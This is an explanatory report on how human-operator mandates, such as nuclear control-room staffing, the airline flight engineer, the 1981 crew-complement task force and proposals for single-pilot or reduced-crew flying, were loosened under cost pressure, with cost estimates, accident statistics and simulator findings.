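# How safety and accountability mandates for human operators eroded under cost pressure

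## What an operator mandate is and how one can end

An operator mandate is a binding rule that a specified kind or number of people must perform or supervise an activity. Some older airliners may not fly without a flight engineer, a third crew member who monitors the instruments, and many documents have no legal force until a notary has witnessed the signature. The firm that runs the activity normally pays the person's wages, so it has a reason to ask for a looser rule when a machine, a video link or a cheaper worker seems able to do the job. In this report, "erosion" means any such loosening, whether the public loses a protection or stops paying for a role that no longer protected anyone.

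Legislatures write some mandates into statute, and regulators write others into licences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a minimum number of licensed operators on site, in the control room and at the controls. Its *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) describes that minimum as a condition of every power reactor operating licence under the NRC's traditional rules. An airliner's crew size comes from certification, in which the manufacturer satisfies the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design is safe to fly. Professions also make mandates. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) notes that AI can draft a company's accounts there, but under the accountancy institute's rules only a human chartered accountant can certify them. A union can bargain for a crew size that no statute mentions, an insurer can refuse to cover a ship or a truck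 without a crew, and a buyer can require a crew in a purchase contract. Whoever wants to remove a mandate has to go back to the body that made it, so a contract clause can disappear in the next bargaining round, but repealing a statute takes a legislative majority.

### Safety and accountability

Mandates have two main justifications, safety and accountability. For safety, the person prevents or limits harm. For accountability, the person verifies something, attests to it, and takes the blame if it is wrong. One person can serve both purposes. An airline captain, for example, handles emergencies and remains responsible for the aircraft while the first officer flies it, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in *Airline and Commercial Pilots*.

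*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a legal study of people placed inside automated decisions, divides the purposes more finely, into nine. Correcting errors and taking over when the machinery breaks down belong to safety. Bearing liability belongs to accountability, and giving reasons to the people a decision affects is close to it. Three fit neither heading well: showing respect for those people, slowing a process down, and helping users deal with a machine. The remaining two seldom appear in an official statement of reasons. A "stand-in" is there to show that somebody has done something about a risk, and a "warm body" is there to keep a job. Crootof and her co-authors suspect that many of the humans now in automated systems are stand-ins.

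Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse claimants of fraud with no human involvement, and a later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong. These figures suggest that reviewers greatly reduced errors but were still a poor safeguard. The comparison is only a rough measure of what reviewers added, because the claims that reached them may have differed from the rest. The state then settled a class action by promising to involve a human in every fraud determination, which is another way an operator mandate can arise.

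It also matters whether the process can run without the person. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on human involvement in AI systems, distinguishes people who must act before the process can produce a decision, whom it compares to a gate, from people who can only step in to block or change one, whom it compares to a switch. The Indian accountant is a gate, because accounts can't be certified without a signature and everyone notices if it is missing. Someone who monitors a control panel is a switch. On an ordinary day the plant runs equally well if that person is asleep, so a mandate for a monitor can erode without any change in the law.

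Accountability can improve safety, because people who will bear the consequences of their mistakes have an incentive to make fewer of them. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) applies this argument to people who oversee autonomous machines. The incentive works only if the person can affect the outcome, which Crootof and colleagues say requires power, information, judgment and time. A person without these is what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for events outside their control.

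In 2017, the captain of the destroyer USS John McCain switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards. The crew lost track of which station was steering, and ten sailors died in the collision that followed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns lawmakers against this kind of scapegoating, arguing that the failures often lie in design choices the human never made.

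### What one post costs

A post that someone must fill at every hour takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 full-time workers at 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays, illness or training. A staffing calculator from soon.works estimates that an American employee is available for about 1,961 hours a year after leave and sickness. Filling all 8,766 hours in a year therefore takes 4.47 employees, which rounds up to five. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses the same number. Its *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) includes a licensed staff big enough for five shift rotations among its criteria for large reactors.

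Nuclear reactor operators earned an average of $121,380 in May 2025, according to BLS (2026). If it takes five operators to staff one position, their wages total $606,900 a year. If the operator on duty watches two reactors instead of one, the wage cost per reactor falls to $303,450, and with four reactors it falls to $151,725. Most of the savings come from the first few increases, since going from one reactor to two saves twice as much per reactor as going from two to four. The legal limit on this kind of sharing is called a supervision ratio, which is the maximum number of workers, cases or machines that one responsible person may oversee at once.

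The calculation differs for airliner cockpit seats, because no aircraft flies all day and airline pilots fly only 75 hours a month on average (they spend another 150 on other duties). If an aircraft flies ten hours a day, it flies 3,650 hours a year. One pilot flies about 900 hours a year, so each seat needs about four pilots. At the mean pay of $288,650 that BLS reports for airline pilots, copilots and flight engineers, filling one seat on one aircraft costs about $1.15 million a year. FAA (2026) estimates that the US commercial fleet had 6,949 aircraft in 2025, made up of 4,626 mainline passenger jets, 894 cargo jets and 1,429 regional aircraft. Filling one seat on all of them would cost roughly $8 billion a year.

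That figure could be too low or too high. BLS counts 103,560 people in the occupation, or seven or eight per seat on a two-pilot fleet, and half of their pay is $14.9 billion. Some of them work outside the airlines, and some are in training, on reserve or flying as relief crew on long routes. The figure could be too high because an airline that removed a seat would presumably remove the junior one, and the mean wage includes captains. But even at $98,560, a wage that about nine in ten airline pilots exceeded in May 2024, four pilots per seat cost $2.7 billion. The sum is similar for railways, where the 46,440 American railroad conductors and yardmasters, at $79,100 each, earn a total of $3.7 billion a year.

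Sums like these explain why an industry will pay for years of studies, lawyers and lobbying over one seat. They also reflect what pilots stand to lose, which is about 28,000 jobs at four pilots per seat. A passenger has only a few dollars of fare and a very small change in risk at stake, and is much less likely to attend the hearing. These stakes don't show whether the seat makes anyone safer.

### How a mandate ends or weakens

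Repeal is the plainest way. The body that made the requirement deletes it, and the firm may then run the activity without the person.

A regulator can instead change the type of rule. A headcount rule fixes the number of people, such as two crew members per train. A performance standard sets a required result, such as a manageable workload, and lets the company show how few people can achieve it. American nuclear regulation now contains both. Before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC required one operator at the controls and a senior operator at the plant or on call. In July 1983 it published a headcount rule with larger crews. In its 2026 guidance, the NRC says those numbers suit large light-water reactors but could be too high or too low for other designs. Under new licensing rules known as Part 53, an applicant proposes its own minimum crew and supports it with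 an analysis of tasks and workload. Part 53 is optional (Code of Federal Regulations, 2026), so the 1983 numbers still bind plants licensed under the older parts. By contrast, the FAA's outcome-based rules for commercial space flight became the only ones available in March 2026, according to the FAA's *Forecast Overview* (2026).

A performance standard can be as strict as a fixed number or stricter, since an honest analysis could call for more people than the old number did, but its strength depends on measuring the result. For large aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum flight crew* (2014) requires a crew "sufficient for safe operation", considering individual workload, access to the controls and the kind of flying. The FAA's guidance on showing compliance, *AC 25.1523-1* (1993), says that workload usually determines the crew size and is much harder to evaluate than whether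 a pilot can reach a lever. It also covers modifications intended to reduce the crew of an aircraft the agency has already approved.

An exemption, or waiver, is a regulator's permission for a named party or class to depart from a rule that stays in force for others. In 2020, NuScale, a developer of small reactors, asked the NRC to approve a control room crew of three licensed operators and no shift technical advisor, the engineer who helps a crew assess an accident. NuScale wanted plants using its design to be able to request exemptions from the 1983 rule. The NRC's staff accepted a plan without the advisor based on a staffing test, a task analysis, the design's lower demands on operators, and the ample time to call for outside help.

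The NRC wrote its review method for such exemptions in 2005 and has largely kept it for Part 53. It tells reviewers to read "staffing plan" wherever the old text has "exemption request". The evidence is much the same, but the legal default has changed because Part 53 sets no staffing number from which an applicant would need an exemption.

A finding of an equivalent level of safety is narrower than an exemption. A regulator might exempt a firm because compliance would be a hardship, but to find equivalence it must determine that an arrangement outside the normal rule is at least as safe as one that follows it. That requires some knowledge of how safe the ordinary arrangement is, which nobody ever measured for many old mandates.

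The remaining routes leave the written requirement in place. Remote substitution means meeting a requirement for a person's presence through a communications link. For example, NRC reviewers will consider a plan in which the engineer who supports the operators is off site. They look at how long an on-site engineer takes to reach the operators, or how long an off-site engineer takes to answer the call. They also check what plant data the engineer can see. How much the substitution reduces safety depends on whether the job ever required physical work or seeing something the data don't show.

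Ratio creep occurs when a supervision ratio rises repeatedly while the law still requires supervision. Each step can look modest, but a supervisor who goes from one machine to two, then four, then eight ends up with seven and a half minutes of attention per machine per hour instead of sixty, while every machine still counts as supervised under the statute.

At some point on that path the supervision becomes nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but the supervisor lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, concluded from experimental results that placing a human alongside an advanced system does not guarantee the human a meaningful role. Their example is European data protection law, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An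 institution can comply by adding a person, who will base the decision largely on what the system reports. A human oversight requirement, which is a legal duty that a person be able to understand, review, override or stop an AI system's output, can fail in the same way. Some mandates are nominal from the day they take effect, without any erosion.

### Judging what a change did

To tell a lost protection from a discarded formality, one needs answers to six questions about the particular mandate.

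- What was the role for? The official reason may not be the only one.
- Who paid for it?
- Who defended it, and did they have jobs or fees at stake? An interested party can still be right, but its evidence needs a second look.
- What evidence did each side offer?
- Who had to prove what? A regulator can make the firm show that the change is safe, or make the defenders show that it is dangerous. Where accidents are rare, neither is easy to show, and the side with the burden of proof is likely to lose.
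- What happened to safety afterwards?

The end of a mandate does not by itself answer the last of these questions. The work may have gone away. BLS attributes the disappearance of flight engineers from new aircraft to technology that automated many of their tasks. The person may also have been adding risk. Crootof and colleagues point out that protecting doctors' jobs is bad for patients if the protected doctors injure more of them. They also list ways in which a human and a machine together can do worse than either alone, including the loss of skills that people no longer practise. Having an operator present does not guarantee safety either. The Three Mile Island operators were at their posts when they uncovered the reactor core, misled by instruments that showed an open valve as closed. More operators reading the same instruments might have made the same mistake.

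It is hard to tell from one firm's accident record whether cutting its crew made it less safe. Suppose serious accidents happen once in a million trips, a firm makes 100,000 trips a year, and dropping a crew member doubles the risk. The expected number of accidents over five years rises from 0.5 to 1, and the chance of having none falls from 61% (e⁻⁰·⁵) to 37% (e⁻¹). Five years without an accident are therefore weak evidence that the change was harmless, and an accident is weak evidence that it was harmful, since the old crew had a 39% chance of at least one over the same period. Stronger evidence requires data from many firms, many years or many near misses, and over many years the equipment, training and traffic also change.

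If a role existed so that someone would check a document and answer for it, the damage from losing the role would show up as fraud, disputes that nobody can resolve, or injured people with no one to sue. Counting accidents is therefore often the wrong way to measure the harm from ending an accountability mandate.

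## The flight engineer: how airliners went from three crew to two

Airliner cockpits once held several specialists besides the pilots. The Boeing 314 flying boat of the late 1930s needed a crew of five, and early 707 jets carried a navigator, a position that disappeared in the early 1960s, according to AirlineRatings' *How have aircraft cockpits changed over the decades?* (2017). Some airlines also carried a radio operator when the pilot could not easily reach the radio. The flight engineer's job outlasted both, and the argument over it is much better documented because in 1981 a presidential panel compared the accident rates of two-person and three-person crews.

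### A rule based on weight

Pan American put a mechanic aboard some of its aircraft in 1933 because its Latin American stations had few people who could repair one, according to a 1981 history in the FAA's staff magazine, *World*. Airlines flying inside the United States kept their mechanics on the ground, but their pilots wanted a third crew member because there were more and more things to watch and operate. The twin-engine DC-3 had 188 items needing the pilots' attention, and the four-engine DC-6 had 445. Lockheed's Constellation had 629, but Lockheed gave 395 of them to a flight engineer with a separate panel, which left the pilots with 234.

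After a run of fatal crashes in early 1947, President Truman appointed a safety board, which advised the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), then responsible for safety rules, to consider a larger crew. In April 1948 the CAB required a flight engineer on every four-engine airliner with a maximum takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (Cole, Wallen and Whiting, 1958) quotes the CAB's reasoning that an engineer could take over "burdensome mechanical duties" when the pilots were flying on instruments, struggling with erratic radio contact or following complicated traffic procedures.

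Weight was a poor measure of that burden, which depends on how the cockpit is laid out. The threshold also excluded the 73,000-pound DC-4, which was involved in most of the 1947 accidents that had prompted the rule. The FAA history suggests that the CAB left the DC-4 out to limit the cost to airlines. The lack of a flight engineer had not caused any of the accidents.

The DC-6 was heavy enough to require a flight engineer, but it had no engineer's panel, so the engineer sat on a folding seat between the pilots and could not reach any of the controls. American Airlines asked for an exemption, arguing that he had nothing to do. The CAB refused, saying that he would be an extra pair of eyes. On the DC-6, the mandate never achieved its stated purpose of relieving the pilots of mechanical work, although an extra lookout may have had some value.

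### Who should sit in the third seat

The CAB didn't say whether the engineer should be a mechanic or a pilot. Eight airlines followed Pan American in using mechanics, four used pilots, and United used both. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) would not admit mechanics, so the mechanics formed the Flight Engineers' International Association (FEIA). The two unions competed for the engineer's job for the next decade.

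By 1958 the dispute threatened to ground Eastern Air Lines, which had about 600 flight engineers and 109 aircraft above the weight threshold. FEIA wanted every engineer to hold a mechanic's licence, and wanted Eastern to keep them even if the government repealed the rule. ALPA answered that jets would need less mechanical attention and closer coordination in flight, so everyone in the cockpit should be able to fly. Both unions cited safety, and each union's proposal would have given the job to its own members. Eastern told Cole and colleagues that its crews with mechanics had done no better than its all-pilot crews.

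American Airlines avoided a strike by giving both unions what they wanted. It kept its mechanics in the engineer's seat and added a third pilot, who rode in the observer's seat of its new jets on full pay with no meaningful duties. Other airlines copied the arrangement, and it took nearly six years of labour trouble and a presidential commission to eliminate the fourth crew member. ALPA's members then held the third seat at all but four US airlines, so their jobs were at stake when manufacturers later designed cockpits without it.

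### Measuring workload instead

In April 1965 the FAA dropped the weight threshold for aircraft certified after January 1, 1964, and instead based the minimum crew on the workload criteria in Part 25, its airworthiness standards for large aircraft. An appendix lists the work to consider when judging a manufacturer's proposed crew, including controlling the flight path, navigating and avoiding collisions. It also lists factors that make this work harder, such as the number, urgency and complexity of the procedures.

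That same year, the FAA approved the DC-9 and the British BAC-111 for a crew of two pilots. Douglas had made the smaller crew possible on the DC-9 by putting all the flight controls within reach of either pilot and all the indicators within view, and by simplifying other systems. The Boeing 737 followed in 1967.

The usual way to show that a crew can handle its workload is task/time-line analysis. Engineers list the actions required in each phase of a flight, place them on a timeline, and calculate how much of the available time they take up. They then compare the result with that of an earlier aircraft, because there is no absolute scale for how much workload is safe. McDonnell Douglas used the DC-9-50 as the baseline for the DC-9-80, a longer DC-9 with a digital autopilot system, and Boeing used the 737 for its planned 757 and 767. Each approval therefore relied on the service record of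 an earlier two-pilot jet.

McDonnell Douglas conceded that the method leaves out mental work. That is a serious gap when the new equipment is an autopilot, because the analysis counts every switch the pilot no longer has to press as a reduction in workload but does not count the work of monitoring the autopilot. Averaging can also hide the busiest minute of an approach, when a third person would be most useful.

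Pilots' own ratings are meant to fill the gap. For the DC-9-80, company and FAA pilots flew a "mini-airline", a simulated schedule in busy airspace by day and night. Each crew flew for three consecutive days, with more landings and longer hours than most airlines would schedule. Observers added equipment failures, late changes of approach and a pilot who pretended to be incapacitated. All the evaluators concluded that two people could fly the aircraft safely. ALPA read the same daily logs and pointed out that the pilots had made numerous errors on flights the FAA classed as low workload, which left it unclear how many they would make when the workload was higher.

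### Third pilots on a two-pilot jet

ALPA could still bargain for more crew than the certified minimum. In November 1966 it adopted a policy that every new type of jet should carry three pilots, and it applied the policy to the 737. The chronology in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) shows that the dispute went very differently from airline to airline.

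At United, arbitrators found that two pilots should eventually be enough, but that a third would add to safety while the aircraft was new. In 1970 a panel ordered three for the next contract. Western, Wien and Frontier then accepted a third pilot. In 1971 an arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly with two because it operated in light traffic and good weather, but endorsed three elsewhere in the country. In 1973 another arbitrator decided that Wien's conditions were more like United's than Aloha's, and ordered three.

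Those rulings did base the need for a third pilot on where and how an airline flies, which is a more precise test than a weight limit. But the third pilot once again sat on the folding seat without essential duties. The best evidence for keeping him was a 1969 study by United and ALPA, in which the third pilot spotted more traffic and more missed procedures than either of the other two. The 1981 panel gave the study little weight because everyone in those cockpits had a stake in the result.

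Airlines eliminated most of the third crew positions on the 737 through bargaining with pilots. Frontier's pilots gave up the position in a 1976 contract. Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two, and stayed out until a presidential board got them to accept the change in 1979. By then only United and Western still flew the 737 with a crew of three.

### The 1981 task force

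The FAA certified the DC-9-80 for two pilots in August 1980, and ALPA responded by threatening a one-day national stoppage the following March. The new Reagan administration still had not filled the top two posts at the FAA when, on March 5, 1981, the president appointed three outsiders to review the decision and the two-pilot cockpits planned for the next generation of airliners. He gave them 120 days. John McLucas had run both the FAA and the Air Force, Fred Drinkwater headed aircraft operations at a NASA research centre, and Howard Leaf was the Air Force's inspector general. ALPA agreed in advance to accept their verdict.

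They borrowed specialists from NASA and the Air Force, held ten days of public hearings, visited manufacturers in the United States and Europe, and rode in cockpits on dozens of flights. ALPA argued that a third pilot added a margin of safety when traffic was heavy, equipment failed or a colleague fell ill, but it didn't generally claim that two pilots were unsafe. This put ALPA at a disadvantage because Part 25 requires only that the proposed crew be sufficient. The FAA maintained that it had to certify any design that met the standard and could not make a manufacturer test a larger crew for comparison.

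McLucas and colleagues first reviewed each side's statistics. An FAA study had found a significantly lower accident rate for two-crew jets after discarding accidents in which the crew played no part. When the panel applied the FAA's criteria consistently, it discarded 50 more accidents, and the two-crew rate was then slightly higher than the three-crew rate, though not significantly. Boeing's study favoured two-pilot jets but did not show that crew size had anything to do with the accidents. ALPA got the opposite result by adding propeller aircraft, which had more crew-related accidents, to the two-crew group.

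The panel then did its own count, using 230 accidents to American scheduled passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accidents, 1971–1980 | Two crew | Three crew | Two-crew rate compared with three-crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 | 54% lower |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 | 16% lower |
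| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 | 11% lower |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 | 65% higher |

The first row appears to favor smaller crews, and it shows the only difference that the panel found statistically significant. Most of that difference comes from the Boeing 747, a three-crew aircraft on which turbulence had injured many people. An event that causes a serious injury officially counts as an accident, and a flight engineer can't do much about turbulence.

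The crew-related rows are more relevant. Their rates favor three-crew jets per flight hour but two-crew jets per departure, because three-crew flights were longer. Dividing one set of rates by the other shows that the average flight lasted about 56 minutes with two crew and about 109 with three, so counting by the hour gives three-crew jets nearly twice as much credit for each takeoff and landing. As the panel said, departures are the better denominator here, because most accidents happen near airports and an extra hour of cruising adds little risk. Still, someone could make the third crew member look useful by quoting only the hourly rates, which are accurate.

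There were too few accidents to settle the matter, whether the rates are calculated per departure or per flight hour. The published rates imply that 23 of the crew-related accidents happened to two-crew jets and 51 to three-crew jets. With those counts, a standard 95% interval for the per-departure comparison runs from a two-crew rate about half the three-crew rate to one nearly 40% higher. The hourly difference is borderline, statistically significant under some versions of the test but not others. The 737 should have offered the cleanest comparison, since airlines flew the same aircraft with both crew sizes, but it showed no significant difference.

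The panel concluded that the two groups' records were statistically indistinguishable, and "therefore" that two-crew aircraft were at least as safe. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because a real difference of 20% or 30% could easily have gone undetected. It is better read as a judgment about which side had the burden of proof.

### The third pair of eyes

ALPA had better evidence in the reports that pilots and controllers voluntarily send to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Two-pilot crews appeared to report straying from their assigned altitude at a significantly higher rate, and they reported more trouble with distractions. The panel repeated both analyses and got similar results. It also looked at near-collisions reported by three-person crews in which someone saw the other aircraft in time to evade it. The third crew member saw it first in 37% of these cases.

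So the crew member with the worst view made more than a third of the sightings. This suggests that a colleague who isn't flying the aircraft is a useful lookout, though it doesn't show how often a pilot would have seen the same traffic a moment later.

The panel set these reports aside because nobody verifies them, crews choose whether to file them, and the database did not record crew size, so the analysts had to infer it from the narratives. For the altitude reports, they could establish crew size in only 86 of 149 cases involving twin-engine aircraft. These are good reasons to distrust a precise rate but weaker reasons to dismiss the finding altogether, because accidents are too rare to reveal a small benefit and reports of close calls are the natural place to look for one.

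The collision record gave little support to ALPA's case. Twelve collisions involved American jet airliners between 1967 and 1979, including one with a two-crew DC-9 that had a third qualified captain in the cockpit. Excluding that collision and those that no crew could have avoided, two-crew jets had 0.220 collisions per million departures, based on three accidents, and three-crew jets had 0.207, based on five. The third crew member's record on other tasks was mixed. In a study of 17 approach and landing accidents, 12 involved three-person crews, and the third member had warned the pilot that the aircraft was off its path in only two of those. The panel preferred to address collisions by equipping aircraft to detect each other electronically, and distractions by keeping cabin business out of the cockpit.

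On July 2, 1981, the task force reported that the DC-9-80 was safe with two pilots and that the 757, 767 and Airbus A310 potentially were too. It saw no safety justification for a third crew member on those three aircraft. It rejected ALPA's proposal to test each new aircraft with both crew sizes because it believed differences in training, experience and personality would obscure any effect of the extra person. It thought pilots' ratings might be the best available measure of workload. But it also observed that pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two were as safe, while pilots used to two tended to disagree, which somewhat weakens the case for relying on their ratings.

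### What happened to the engineers

Boeing had wanted a two-person cockpit for the 757 and 767 since the 1970s, at least as an option, because it would reduce weight and operating costs for airlines, according to Boeing's *767-300 Flight Deck Detail*. A 1981 estimate put the cost of a third pilot at $200,000 a year for each jet, including training, because each jet needed four crews to stay in regular use. But airlines with strong unions had promised to keep a third crew member, including Eastern, the 757's launch customer, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Even after the task force reported, *757/767 Flight Crew Interface* (Hancock, 1981) still described two-crew and three-crew versions of both aircraft.

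The pilots' resistance then collapsed quickly. On August 13, 1981, six weeks after the report, United's pilots ratified a contract that let the airline fly the 737 with two people and the 767 with whatever crew the FAA approved. ALPA had waived its three-pilot policy to allow this. Its promise to abide by the panel's findings must have helped, but so did the deregulation of American airlines in 1978, which exposed United to rivals that already flew with two. An official of United's pilots' union said that the extra pilot had put them at a competitive disadvantage. Boeing converted 767s already built for a crew of three to fly with two, though Ansett, an Australian airline, kept a flight engineer on its 767s for a while.

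Existing three-crew designs kept their engineers because they were certified for a crew of three. Boeing continued to build 747s with an engineer's station until the two-pilot 747-400 replaced them around 1990. Stickney notes in *The Final American Airliner Built For A Three-Person Cockpit* that almost every commercial aircraft now flies with two pilots.

Fatal accident rates have fallen several-fold since 1981, while two-pilot crews have gone from flying a large minority of American departures to flying nearly all of them. The decline rules out the worst fears about removing the engineer, but it doesn't show how much the engineer contributed to safety. Collision warning systems, better engines and better crew training arrived over the same years, and no fleet of modern three-crew jets exists for comparison. Most plausibly, automation had taken over most of the engineer's work, and the airlines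 also gave up a lookout, whose modest contribution electronics later replaced.

Some of the panel's advice was adopted much later than its verdict. It had urged the FAA to put working airline pilots on its certification teams, and manufacturers to make more use of simulated airline flights. In May 2026 Boeing finished testing the cockpit of its 777-9 with more than 200 pilots from customer airlines, who faced surprise malfunctions in a simulator. It was the first time the company had used airline crews in this way, according to Boeing's *Airline pilots advance 777-9 human factors testing* (2026). ALPA now defends the two-pilot crew it once opposed. Its position, according to Freeze's *Aviation's Safeguard*, is that two experienced, well-trained and rested pilots are an airliner's most vital safety feature.

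## The second pilot: why single-pilot airliners have not been approved

Once the flight engineer had gone, two pilots became the minimum crew. Manufacturers have since proposed two ways to go below that minimum. In extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), two pilots take off and land together, but one sleeps for part of the cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is aboard for the whole flight. If the lone pilot collapses during eMCO, the aircraft has to fly safely until the other pilot wakes up, but in single-pilot operations it would have to land itself.

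The obstacle to both ideas is a separate rule on how many pilots operators must use, not the workload standard for certifying large aircraft. In the United States, federal rules require scheduled airlines to use at least two pilots, whatever the aircraft's certificate allows. In the European Union, commercial flights need two pilots if the aircraft has jet engines or more than nine passenger seats (Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*).

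Regulators let one pilot fly some small jets, including Cessna's Citation 525, the Pilatus PC-24 and the HondaJet, so the stricter operating rule for airliners doesn't depend on a belief that one person can't fly a jet. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) points out that Europe judges the minimum crew of small and large aircraft by nearly the same workload test. It explains the stricter rule partly by the death toll of an airliner crash, which would be ten to a hundred times higher.

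### What the airlines would save

By the figures given earlier, one cockpit seat costs the US commercial fleet roughly $8 billion a year. In 2017, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that airliners with no pilots at all would save the industry about $35 billion a year worldwide. The more immediate interest is in reducing crews on long-haul flights, which often carry a third or fourth pilot so that pilots can take turns resting. Reuters reported in June 2021 that Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus on flying the A350 with one pilot in the cockpit for much of the cruise.

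Suppose a long-haul jet flies 14 hours a day, or 5,110 hours a year, and eMCO removes one relief pilot from every flight. At 900 flying hours per pilot a year, the airline needs 5.7 fewer pilots for that aircraft, which saves about $1.6 million a year at the average pay of US airline pilots. The actual saving would probably be smaller, since relief pilots tend to be junior and earn less.

Zon and Roelen expected eMCO to save airlines almost nothing. They went through an airline's costs by category and found that eMCO would leave most of them unchanged, while airlines would have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training. This result depends on their assumption that the legal limits on pilots' duty hours would stay the same, in which case a two-pilot crew might be better rested but could not fly any further. Yet they define eMCO as a way to extend flight time by letting the minimum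 crew rest in flight, so their assumption excludes the main reason an airline would want it.

The same assumption matters for safety. Pilots who tried eMCO in a simulator worried about flights that could reach their destination within the legal hours only if the rest period went to plan. Waking a colleague early on such a flight would mean landing somewhere else, so the lone pilot may be more reluctant to call for help when eMCO is saving more money.

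### Flying alone in a simulator

Zon and Roelen's report was part of a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which manufacturers had approached about both ideas. EASA hired the Dutch and German aerospace research centres, NLR and DLR, to find out whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. The centres reviewed research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. Their final reports came out in June 2025.

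Airline pilots already fly alone for short periods while the other pilot uses the toilet or takes a "controlled rest", a nap that European guidance limits to 45 minutes, with another 20 minutes to recover before taking control. For many emergencies, Zon and Roelen treated eMCO as a longer version of this nap, lasting up to 150 minutes, including the time needed to wake up and get back to work.

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested what happens when something goes wrong while one pilot is resting. In September 2024, nine crews each flew two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain left the cockpit for a simulated rest break, spent at a coffee bar or in a briefing room, and the co-pilot flew alone.

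On a flight to Buenos Aires, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then got worse, while high winds closed Lisbon, the most likely place to land. On a flight to San Francisco, one hydraulic system overheated and another lost its fluid just as the captain returned. Captains were back within about three minutes of being called. But to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, they were supposed to watch without acting or helping to make decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

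In eight of the 18 flights, the co-pilot chose where to divert without waiting for the captain, and four of those crews later changed the choice. One co-pilot picked Lisbon without noticing that it was closed, and discovered the mistake only while briefing the captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure and noticed because a second alarm sounded. A colleague in the next seat might catch slips like these at once.

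Much also went well. Every co-pilot shut off the correct hydraulic pumps, and the aircraft's displays helped returning captains catch up quickly. Most co-pilots coped with the workload, though three rated the mental demands of the hydraulic failure above eight out of ten, including two who rated them ten. The autopilot kept working throughout. Several pilots said the same emergency would have been much harder in an older Airbus.

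Captains broke the 15-minute rule on 11 of the 18 flights, typically by helping with landing calculations or joining the decision. This is understandable, since the captain is legally responsible for the aircraft and the rule requires them to wait during an emergency. But Zon and Roelen warn that people who have just woken up are poor judges of their own fitness. A rule that most captains ignore would do little to protect passengers.

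No crew flew these emergencies with both pilots in the cockpit from the start, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes a normal crew would also have made. The captains also hadn't been asleep before returning to the cockpit, which probably made their return look easier than it would be on a real flight.

### Real sleep, few crews

Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, did let pilots sleep. They planned to test ten crews twice each in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig, but got only five crews, once each. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep. Each first officer later napped in the cockpit with an eye mask and earplugs while the captain flew.

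Two crews completed the full rest period, and their first officers slept for an average of 99 minutes. For the other three crews, the researchers closed the destination airport after 67 minutes and started an engine fire three minutes later. The crews with a newly woken first officer took an average of 1.0 minute to press the fire button, compared with 0.9 minutes for the crews who had finished resting well before the fire.

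That is somewhat reassuring, but in one of the three interrupted crews the first officer judged himself unfit to act and the captain did both jobs. Sleep recordings were available for two of the interrupted first officers, and both woke from light sleep, so the experiment may have missed the worst grogginess. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes.

More worrying, four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and Zon and Roelen say that several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. The early start and the ban on coffee and snacks probably made the fatigue worse than on a real flight. Captains also moved around less and called the cabin less often to avoid waking their colleague, so a rest period for one pilot can make it harder for the other to stay awake.

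### When the lone pilot is incapacitated

A second pilot can notice when the first is ill and take over. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite American accident data from 1980 to 1989, when 51 pilots on scheduled airline flights became incapacitated and a colleague landed safely each time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, and all the deaths were on flights with one pilot. These figures clearly show the value of a second pilot, though they probably exaggerate the difference in risk, because accident files are likely to leave out many cases in which a lone pilot recovered in time.

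Complete incapacitation is rare. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) puts medical incapacitation in flight at up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite the same American research but give the figure per ten million hours, so one of the reports is wrong by a factor of ten. If 6,949 aircraft each fly ten hours a day, as in the earlier estimate for the US fleet, the higher rate implies about 11 cases a year and the lower rate about one.

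Milder problems are far more common. In a survey of 6,300 pilots in late 2023, respondents reported noticing a colleague's "subtle" incapacitation about twice per thousand flight hours, more than 4,000 times the higher rate for medical incapacitation. The figure is very rough because the survey did not define the term and reached pilots partly through their unions. Of the pilots who gave usable descriptions of what they had seen or experienced, 39% mentioned fatigue and 28% mentioned stomach illness. A drowsy or sick pilot, the typical case, is harder for a machine to recognise than an unconscious one.

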